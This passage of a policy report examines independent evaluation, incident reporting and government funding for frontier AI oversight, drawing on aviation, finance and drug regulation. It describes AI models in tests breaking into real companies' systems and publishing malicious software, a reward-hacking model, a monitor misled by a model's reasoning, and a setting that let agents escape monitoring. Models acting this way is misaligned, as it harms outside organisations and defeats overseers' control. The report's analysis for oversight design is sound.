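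In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, after test flights showed a similar problem there. The new version could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as the original could. It could do this repeatedly, and it relied on one sensor.

Boeing decided it did not have to send the FAA a new safety assessment. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known about it. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. The company had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training, so it had a strong reason to make the MAX look as much like the older 737 as possible.

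On both flights that crashed, a false reading from the single sensor set off MCAS, and it kept pushing the nose down.

#### What the investigations found

An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response in four seconds. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

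Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. A jury later acquitted the only pilot who stood trial.

Delegation doesn't explain everything. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fault might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency gave pilots new instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

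#### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA now approves each new member of a manufacturer's unit and assigns FAA staff to advise them. Members can speak to the FAA directly, and the manufacturer faces penalties if its managers interfere with their work. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical new design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

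These are good rules, but Boeing still paid the employees. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act found that managers could still punish them through decisions on pay and layoffs.

An AI regulator with too few staff will be tempted to delegate in the same way. It should itself assess any safeguard whose failure would be catastrophic, and reconsider delegating the assessment of any other safeguard whenever the developer starts to rely on it more. MCAS looked minor when the FAA decided how closely to examine it. Similarly, a monitor first used to watch a chatbot would need closer examination if it became the only safeguard protecting the company's servers from an AI agent.

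### A pooled fund

Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from public money or a common industry fund, so that they depend less on any one developer. Each developer could pay a levy into the fund, much as drug companies pay fees towards FDA reviews. If the levy were 0.1% of revenue, Heron's developer would owe $2 million a year, whatever the evaluator found.

The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was well above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors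 were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories also cut their pollution.

The experiment tested all of these changes together, so it doesn't show how much the fund would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Repeat checks are also harder to apply to AI, because two good evaluators may honestly disagree about Heron's risk, while a second technician can measure the same chimney. Still, this evidence is much stronger than anything published on AI auditors.

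Evaluators need access as well as funding, so Anthropic's proposal would also entitle them to the unredacted risk report, the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to their questions. Each evaluator would publish a review stating whether it agreed with the company's conclusions and considered the redactions appropriate. It couldn't reveal confidential information, but would otherwise be largely free to criticise the company. These terms are far clearer than the Accord's. A law should also set the levy, because developers that controlled the fund's budget could agree to underfund it.

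### A standards body modelled on FINRA

The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026 follows the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA's members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

The body Hassabis proposes would also get most of its money from industry, enough to hire leading experts and pay for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. At first, developers would share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Developers would help design the tests initially, but the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret.

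The proposal was popular with the companies it would regulate. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported it and that Altman and Elon Musk spoke favorably of it. Even David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who generally opposes licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop and which would put the body under the SEC.

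FINRA's record is mixed. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokers find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but did not use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

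#### Five unresolved questions

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think a body like FINRA could work, but only if its designers settle five questions first.

1. Independence. FINRA has more public members than industry members on its board. Even so, critics worry that the public members' own interests gradually shift, so a majority on paper may not be enough.
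2. National security. No inspection of a stockbroker has ever produced a national security secret, but tests of frontier models soon will. The body would also have early access to every leading model, which would make it a prime target for spies. If it kept close to the intelligence agencies for protection, it could turn into one of them. If it kept too far away, it might miss dangers that only those agencies know how to look for.
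3. Legitimacy. Other governments may not accept the judgement of an American body that American companies pay for. The public may not trust it either if it tests for cyberattacks and ignores jobs and privacy.
4. Access and talent. Companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and most people who can test frontier models well work for them.
5. Measurement. Evaluators have no settled science to rely on, and a certificate describes a model on one day, although the developer may change it the next.

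One proposal would separate the work of writing standards, building test equipment and evaluating models. Industry would pay for shared equipment, but no AI company's money would go towards the standards. This split is sensible because a company can gain much more easily from a weak definition of "safe" than from a well-funded test laboratory. It does less to secure access to models, which depends on legal powers, or to attract talent, which depends on salaries.

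Government supervision creates its own conflict of interest. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president. He writes that by September the Treasury's version had the new body reporting to a Treasury official, which would leave it open to the same political misuse as a government veto.

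Gadinis prefers the way accountants set international standards. Their standards committee began in 1973 as a professional club, and the SEC refused to recognise its rules until the committee reformed. In 2001 its members became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and began to draw salaries from a separate foundation. Securities regulators later gained a veto over who sits on the board, but not over the standards.

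That design protects the people who write the rules from industry and politicians, but companies still choose and pay the auditors who apply them. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for work other than auditing, and approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed in 2001. An AI standards board would have the same problem unless someone other than the AI companies assigned the evaluators.

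### Examiners inside the company

Most outside evaluators test a model over the internet shortly before release. They can learn how it responds to their questions, but not whether the developer would notice if it misbehaved on an internal server. Charnock and colleagues argue for embedded assessments, in which evaluators work in the developer's offices with roughly the same access as an employee.

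In March 2026 one person from METR spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and the findings were well worth that time. The evaluator found that changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from a different program, so most of it would escape monitoring. METR said this flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone who didn't know the company's systems. Because of a bug, agents started by other agents had also gone completely unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed the bug within a day.

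A second assessment had worse conditions. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved. They also had so many records to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. The evaluators disclosed these limits in their report.

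Anthropic has since committed to hosting evaluators permanently, with desks, company laptops and access similar to its own risk team's. OpenAI has also promised employee-like access, and its November pilot is a first step toward providing it.

Charnock and colleagues propose making such assessments continuous. Evaluators would have the same access as comparable employees, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request for more. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The company could remove sensitive details but not embarrassing findings, and the evaluators would state whether the cuts affected their conclusions. Serious problems would go to a named executive and then to the board. These are the best terms anyone has proposed for freedom to publish, although the company could still end the arrangement if it didn't like the reports.

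#### Government examiners

A government examiner with legal powers can inspect a company without being invited. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every American nuclear plant, and federal bank examiners work permanently inside banks with more than $500 billion in assets. If a regulator put six examiners in each of the six companies that signed the Accord, it would need 36 people, almost as many as the AI Office's whole safety team.

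Access is only useful if the regulator acts on what its examiners find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. Depositors knew nothing about them, because bank supervisors keep their findings secret. An AI regulator should publish serious warnings that a developer hasn't resolved by a deadline, leaving out whatever would help an attacker.

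For now, private evaluators with guaranteed access are the more practical choice, because METR and others already have the skills. A law could give them the same right of entry that inspectors have and require a pooled fund to pay them. Government examiners could then join them for work that needs classified information.

### Stopping developers from shopping for an easy evaluator

Evaluator shopping means choosing the evaluator likely to demand the least. Suppose three qualified evaluators would object to Heron's safeguards with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10%. A developer that wants an easy launch hires the third and faces a 10% chance of an objection, compared with 30% if someone else picks the evaluator at random. Over time, if developers choose freely, the strictest evaluator also loses customers and may relax its standards to win them back.

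#### Licensing and ratings

A licence keeps out evaluators who are incompetent or financially tied to a developer. California has begun to build a licensing system. S.B. 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" and lets the state set requirements for their expertise, methods and independence, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that a companion bill, A.B. 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version describes procedures for suspending an auditor or ending its registration, which any registry needs to be effective.

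But the third evaluator in the example could also be licensed. Licensing sets a minimum standard, and a developer can still look for an evaluator that barely meets it.

Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning. Ratings would help most if they measured whether evaluators find real faults. An agency could test this by giving each evaluator a model with known hidden flaws and publishing which evaluators found them. Anthropic has already made such a model, Hacker-Opus, which tends to chase rewards in harmful ways. Anthropic's automated tests failed to detect severe misalignment in it, even though it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

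#### Random assignment

Random assignment addresses the problem most directly, and the Gujarat experiment is a good reason to try it. Anthropic would assign highly rated evaluators at random, especially in high-stakes cases.

Companies that benefit from choosing their own assessors will resist random assignment. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit-rating agencies to securities, but the final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. AI also has so few qualified evaluators that a random draw could send a biology specialist to test a model's hacking ability. The agency should draw separately for each subject and make each assignment last about two years, because an embedded evaluator needs months to learn a company's systems.

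#### Cooling-off periods

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and senior auditors face a similar rule for top financial jobs at their clients. Charnock and colleagues suggest a comparable wait before AI evaluators work for a company they assessed or its competitors. The restriction on working for competitors also protects trade secrets, which should make developers more willing to give evaluators access.

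Assessors could earn far more at a leading developer, so if they have to go a year without a job offer from any of them, the fund would have to pay them well or support them during the wait. Legislators shouldn't bar everyone who has ever worked for a developer, since that would exclude many of the people who know how to do the job. Former employees could disclose the connection and assess a different company. Owning shares in a developer is a worse conflict of interest than having worked for one, and anyone who still owns them should have to sell before joining an assessment.

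## Monitoring after release and reopening an assessment

Even a well-paid, independent evaluator has to judge a model before the public has used it. At 10 million sessions a day, Heron's customers will exceed the testers' 3,000 sessions in under a minute, and some of them will find abilities that the testers missed. The developer will add tools, as Heron's did in April, and people will keep attacking the safeguards. Researchers got past Fable 5's filters within days of its launch.

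A model's record in public use can also provide reassurance. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable as long as somebody would have noticed an incident. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the same model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test in January. This happened before release, so it doesn't contradict METR, but it shows that a serious event can go unnoticed for months.

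### From a signal to a revised judgement

Suppose that in February a water company tells Heron's developer that someone has used Heron to get into its network. The developer then has seven jobs:

1. Collect signals. It puts the complaint together with its own monitoring alerts, bug reports, research papers and news stories.
2. Classify the incident. Staff decide how bad it is, how bad it could have become, whether it is still going on, and which version of Heron was involved.
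3. Report it. A named person sends the regulator the known facts by the deadline and labels guesses as guesses.
4. Investigate. Staff preserve the logs and find out whether a filter failed, a thief used a customer's account, or Heron acted on its own.
5. Correct the fault. The developer might strengthen a filter, switch off a tool, limit the model to vetted users or withdraw it.
6. Tell others. Other water companies need a warning, and so do developers whose models may have the same weakness.
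7. Revise the original judgement. If the January assessment assumed that a skilled team would need 200 hours to get past the filter, and this attacker needed an afternoon, blocking this one attack doesn't make the assessment right.

Developers already do much of this for misuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations Anthropic disrupted over about eight months, in areas including cyberattack, fraud and biology. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought appropriate. Correcting the original assessment is the easiest step to skip, because once the fix works, nobody is waiting for the developer to admit that the assessment was too optimistic.

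### What counts as an incident, and how soon to report it

California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". The text of California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- someone gets into, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
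- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

The European list is broader. According to the law firm BCLP, the two shortest deadlines in the EU Code are for critical infrastructure and cybersecurity breaches. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also lists serious harm to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights.

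| | California, S.B. 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that it happened, or has good reason to believe so | The developer learns that its model was involved |
| A death | 15 days, if it fits the definition above | 72 hours, on the same condition | 10 days |
| Theft of weights, with no injuries | No report | No report | 5 days |
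| A serious break-in at another company, with no injuries | No report, unless it causes a catastrophe | No report, unless it causes a catastrophe | 5 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, if it fits the definition | 72 hours, if it fits the definition | 2 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days, if it fits the definition | 72 hours, if it fits the definition | 15 days |
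| A model deceiving its developer | 15 days, if it fits the definition | 72 hours, if it fits the definition | Not listed unless harm follows |
| An incident that puts lives in imminent danger | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | An update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

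Both states require reports too late. If a thief copied Heron's weights in March, the developer would not have to tell California until someone was hurt, when a warning would be much less useful. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal would require developers to report stolen weights whether or not anyone had been harmed. It keeps California's 15-day deadline but counts from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that the theft occurred.

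New York's 72 hours is a better deadline because a company can write the required report in three days and amend it later. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's law lacks the whistleblower protections in California's. This is a weakness because employees will often be the first to know about an incident.

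Europe's wider definition covers more incidents, but developers have to decide what "serious" means. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), its draft guidance on incidents, covers high-risk AI systems and leaves general-purpose models to a separate article of the AI Act. So if hospital software built on Heron harmed patients, the software company and Heron's developer might each have to report, to different authorities.

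Members of the public can also report incidents to California through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state keeps individual reports confidential but must publish anonymised totals every year, starting in January 2027. The first total could easily be zero because the definition of an incident is so narrow.

### The test incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found suspicious records on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By 24 July it had identified three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April.

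On 27 July Anthropic notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments were involved. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July.

In each test, the model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional network. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and got into a database of live customer or business data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems before an automatic check removed it about an hour later. An unreleased research model broke into a third company, then concluded that its target was real and stopped.

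Anthropic's first search missed some of the records, which the company found in August while collecting material for METR. They included evidence of the January break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed this fourth incident on 9 September, about eight months after it happened.

California's law covered none of the four incidents. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide anything from it. New York's law, which was not yet in force, would not have covered them either. In Europe, the five-day deadline might have applied. Counting from 24 July, it would have expired the day before Anthropic disclosed the incidents publicly. But lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers tests, and the July account mentions no report to a regulator.

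The victims and the public therefore found out because Anthropic looked and then chose to tell them. The states should count unauthorised access to an outsider's systems as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

#### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic thought the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the record and adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

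Anthropic now identifies two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which led them to explain away inconvenient evidence, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It says its claims about what the models believed were too strong because it based them only on what the models wrote. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Before doing harm, the models always claimed, correctly, that the repeat was a simulation, so these rates may not hold in the real world.

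The quick disclosure was right about the main facts but largely wrong about the cause, which is a good reason to ask developers for facts within 72 hours and an explanation several weeks later.

#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the repairs. The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, as well as some of its training. It installed software that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment. Its testing partners must now commit to checking that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, telling the model which targets are off limits, and monitoring every run live.

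Anthropic's pre-release tests now also include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic had already raised its estimate of misalignment risk, so it reached the seventh job, revising the judgement. A company that treated the break-ins as a configuration error could have skipped that job.

METR is now investigating all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. In a post on 28 July, METR had set out the questions an outside investigation should answer and the access it might need. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' work.

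### What drug regulators do after approval

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced S.B. 53, recommended a system for reporting adverse events. In medicine, an adverse event is any harm that follows the use of a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. American drug companies must report serious and unexpected adverse events to the FDA within 15 days.

Doctors and patients can report adverse drug reactions too, but most reactions go unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. AI incidents may be reported even less often, because a patient knows which drug they took, while a company whose network is hacked may never learn that a model was involved.

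Reports also don't include a count of exposures. Two hundred reports of liver failure are alarming if 10,000 people took the drug, but much less so if 10 million did. Drug regulators partly compensate by comparing proportions of reports. Suppose 30 of 500 reports about Heron concern its biology filter, or 6%, compared with 50 of 5,000 reports about other models, or 1%. That sixfold difference is a good reason to examine the filter, but it doesn't prove a fault, since one news story about Heron could have prompted most of the reports.

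#### Vioxx

Incident reports are worst at revealing an increase in a problem that is already common. Many older people who take painkillers would have heart attacks anyway, so no individual doctor could tell that the painkiller Vioxx was causing more of them.

The first clear warning came from a trial of about 8,000 patients in 2000, in which people taking the painkiller Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as people taking an older one, naproxen. Its manufacturer, Merck, argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. The FDA could not simply order a new label, so it negotiated with Merck until one appeared in April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans had taken it by then.

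Congress responded in 2007 by giving the FDA power to order label changes and further studies. It also told the agency to build what became Sentinel, a system for searching the health records of many millions of people. Insurers and hospital groups keep their own records in a common format. The FDA sends them a query, and they return summary figures that the agency uses to compare people who took a drug with similar people who didn't.

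An AI regulator could copy this design. It would ask every developer the same question, such as how many of last month's sessions set off the biology filter and how many sessions there were in total. The answers would supply the missing count of exposures without giving a government millions of private conversations. Unlike insurers, which don't make the drugs they report on, developers would be reporting on their own products, so an evaluator working inside each company should check the figures.

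Even then, the regulator would rarely see both what the model wrote and the harm that followed. Sentinel works because the same record often includes both the prescription and the heart attack. Heron's output is in the developer's logs, but the evidence of harm is on a victim's computer. If Heron made ordinary online fraud 20% more common, nobody could detect the increase from incident reports, and it would be hard to detect any other way.

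### How aviation investigates

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that fields such as aviation and healthcare look for patterns and root causes in data on near misses as well as accidents. American pilots, mechanics and controllers can report near misses in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976, so the reports don't go straight to the FAA, which could punish the people who write them. NASA removes names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

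The waiver would transfer well to AI, because an engineer who has left a test environment open should have a reason to report it immediately. Anonymity would be much harder to copy, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. A report that a model escaped during a certain kind of test might be enough to identify the company.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft accidents. It is independent of the FAA, which certified the aircraft and may have made a mistake. The board can demand evidence, and people suing for damages can't use its reports in court, which makes it easier for everyone to be candid. But it can only make recommendations, which the FAA must answer within 90 days and may refuse. If the FAA agrees and issues an airworthiness directive, nobody may legally fly the affected aircraft without complying.

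AI has no independent investigation board like aviation's. METR's work at Anthropic is the closest equivalent, but METR does it under a contract the company agreed to. Aviation's division of powers would suit AI well. An independent investigator with a legal right to the logs would establish what happened, and a regulator would then order everyone running the affected version to apply a fix by a set date.

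Such a system would also need to work across borders, since a model tested in California can break into a server in France. Uuk reports a warning from the Commission's Henna Virkkunen that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are often international and likely to recur. But when Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, they found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

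### Recalling a model

A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, but customers may depend on it, as the security teams using Mythos 5 did in June. Going back to the previous version can also bring back faults that the developer has since fixed. Developers should therefore keep one older version patched and ready to take over. Withdrawing a model also does nothing about stolen copies.

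Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. Hosting sites can delete the file and law-abiding companies can stop using it, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep using and copying it indefinitely. There are also no central logs of its use, so nobody knows how many people use the model or for what.

This makes the assessment before release far more important for an open model. A developer could also offer the model on its own servers for six months before publishing the weights, to gather evidence from use while it can still withhold them. After publication, a regulator can do little except protect the likely targets. If an open model proved good at attacking water systems, the authorities would have to warn the water companies and help them repair their software.

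### Running a triage desk

Someone has to read and triage all these reports. Singer and colleagues count the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. A triage desk has to filter enough reports to keep up with the volume without discarding the important ones.

Anthropic's follow-up search in August and September covered about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. At a minute each, one person would need about 77 working years to review the flagged transcripts. Claude reviewed them instead, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

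Both automatic and human reviewers make mistakes. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was happening. Some of the company's human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. A desk should therefore judge an incident by what the model did and what it reached, regardless of the model's explanation. In the most dangerous categories, a second person should have to agree before anyone closes a case.

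The desk should sort reports first by how bad the event would be if the report were true, then by how likely the report is to be true. A vague message about a model helping someone with a pathogen should reach a specialist before 300 well-documented complaints about rude answers. To limit the number of reports, developers could report severe incidents individually and send minor ones and near misses in a monthly log, with a count for each version of the model.

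Suppose the desk receives 10,000 reports a month, five of them serious. An automatic filter passes on 95% of the serious reports and 2% of the rest. The staff then have about 205 reports to read each month, or roughly ten each working day, and the filter rejects a serious one about every four months. If it rejected one serious report in a given month, someone who reread 200 of that month's rejected reports at random would have only a 2% chance of finding it.

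The desk could measure its misses with much less work by adding 100 realistic fake reports of serious problems to the queue and counting how many reach a person. If only 80 do, the filter is probably missing about a fifth of the real ones too, and the desk should loosen it and accept having more reports to read.

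## Building lasting staff, funding and response capacity in government

A few people can staff a triage desk that handles ten reports a day, but they are needed every working day for years, whichever party is in power. Testers and examiners are needed just as continuously. Governments have opened AI testing bodies quickly but have had more trouble keeping them staffed, funded and led.

### What a permanent assessor needs

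If an assessor exists only because a minister created it, the next minister can abolish it or change its job. The assessor's duties should therefore be set out in law, along with a right to see models before release. Without that right, a developer can stop cooperating after an unwelcome finding. The AI Office has a legal mandate and can demand access to models, although mainly those already on the market, while CAISI has no legal mandate and cannot demand access.

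Specialists are the scarcest resource. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, assumes a salary of $195,200 for each technical post, or about $350,000 with overheads. That salary is at the top of the ordinary federal scale, and leading developers pay several times as much. The work itself can partly make up for the lower pay, because nobody at a company gets to compare all the leading models using secret intelligence about attackers. Agencies should still pay senior specialists above the normal scale, which NIST already has the power to do.

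The assessor also needs its own computing power, because a developer that supplies the computing time decides how much testing happens. IFP budgets only about 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing, which looks low for a body that has to run each long simulated attack many times. Secure premises take even longer to arrange, since nobody can build and approve rooms for classified work during a 30-day review.

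Finally, the money has to last. Few good engineers will leave a company for a job whose funding might end next October.

### Staff and budgets compared

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. IFP puts CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. At $350,000 a post, $10 million would employ 28 specialists and leave almost nothing for computing.

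The figures below are approximate, and some are a year or two old.

| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | At most 28 technical posts on $10 million | $10 million, plus the loan | Congress, a year at a time |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | $80 million | British government |
| EU AI Office | More than 125, including 38 on AI safety | No separate annual figure; about €46.5 million at launch | European Commission |
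| FDA drug centre | 5,000 to 6,000 before layoffs in 2025 | More than $2 billion | Mostly company fees |
| FAA certification service | More than 1,300 | $200 million to $300 million | Congress |

The FAA is a better guide to how many people an AI assessor needs than the FDA's drug centre, which also oversees thousands of older medicines and their factories. The FAA deals with a few large manufacturers, and even with 1,300 people it delegates much of its checking to them. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's in-house certification unit had about 45 staff, more than CAISI's whole budget would pay for.

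IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to run basic tests and $84 million to do everything assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The largest item in the bigger budget is $24.6 million for developing tests and standards. Running the tests and monitoring the field would cost another $13.7 million. IFP assumes that tests can go many years without a major update, so $84 million could be too little if they need updating sooner. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it matched Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. But that figure is high because the American budget is larger, and testing Heron costs about the same in either country.

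The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, close to IFP's lower estimate. It prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI and CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the institute's first director left soon after President Trump took office in 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it more work on national security and foreign competitors. He didn't need a vote in Congress because no law had created the institute.

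The staff kept testing models, but the centre's leadership was unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director while keeping his own job. By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the administration's new term for AI.

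Control was also moving to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says Lutnick invited two White House officials around April to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior people to the White House, and an official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

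Closer ties to the White House might bring the centre more money and attention, and would help its testers reach the president's advisers quickly in an emergency. But those advisers also promote the American AI industry, and critics worry that they will soften or withhold findings that embarrass it. A better arrangement would let the centre warn the White House immediately but have the centre's own director decide how to word its findings and whether to publish them.

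CAISI's publication record already gives some reason for concern. In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Budd raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is slightly too strong. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and later guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. Both are useful, but neither assesses an American model.

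#### Putting the centre into law

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the centre a legal basis. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both, saying nobody yet knew the right figures.

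Support for CAISI has not yet led to more funding. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop (2026)). Authorising the centre in law wouldn't guarantee funding either, because Congress decides each year how much to provide. The law would still make it harder for one cabinet secretary to close the centre or change its purpose. At almost no cost, legislators could also give the director a fixed term and set a deadline for publishing each finding.

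### Drug-company user fees

When Congress won't fund a regulator adequately, the usual solution is to charge the companies it regulates. The best-documented example is the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies had complained for years that the FDA reviewed applications too slowly, and the agency replied that it had too few reviewers.

The system works like this:

1. A company pays a fee when it applies to sell a new drug. In fiscal year 2026 the fee was about $4.7 million for an application that included clinical data. The company pays whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and a small business can get its first fee waived.
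2. Companies also pay about $442,000 a year for each approved prescription product. These annual fees supply 80% of the revenue, so the agency's income doesn't depend much on how many applications arrive.
3. The FDA can spend the money only on the drug-review programme. It can collect fees only if Congress also provides a minimum amount, which stops legislators from using the fees to replace all public funding.
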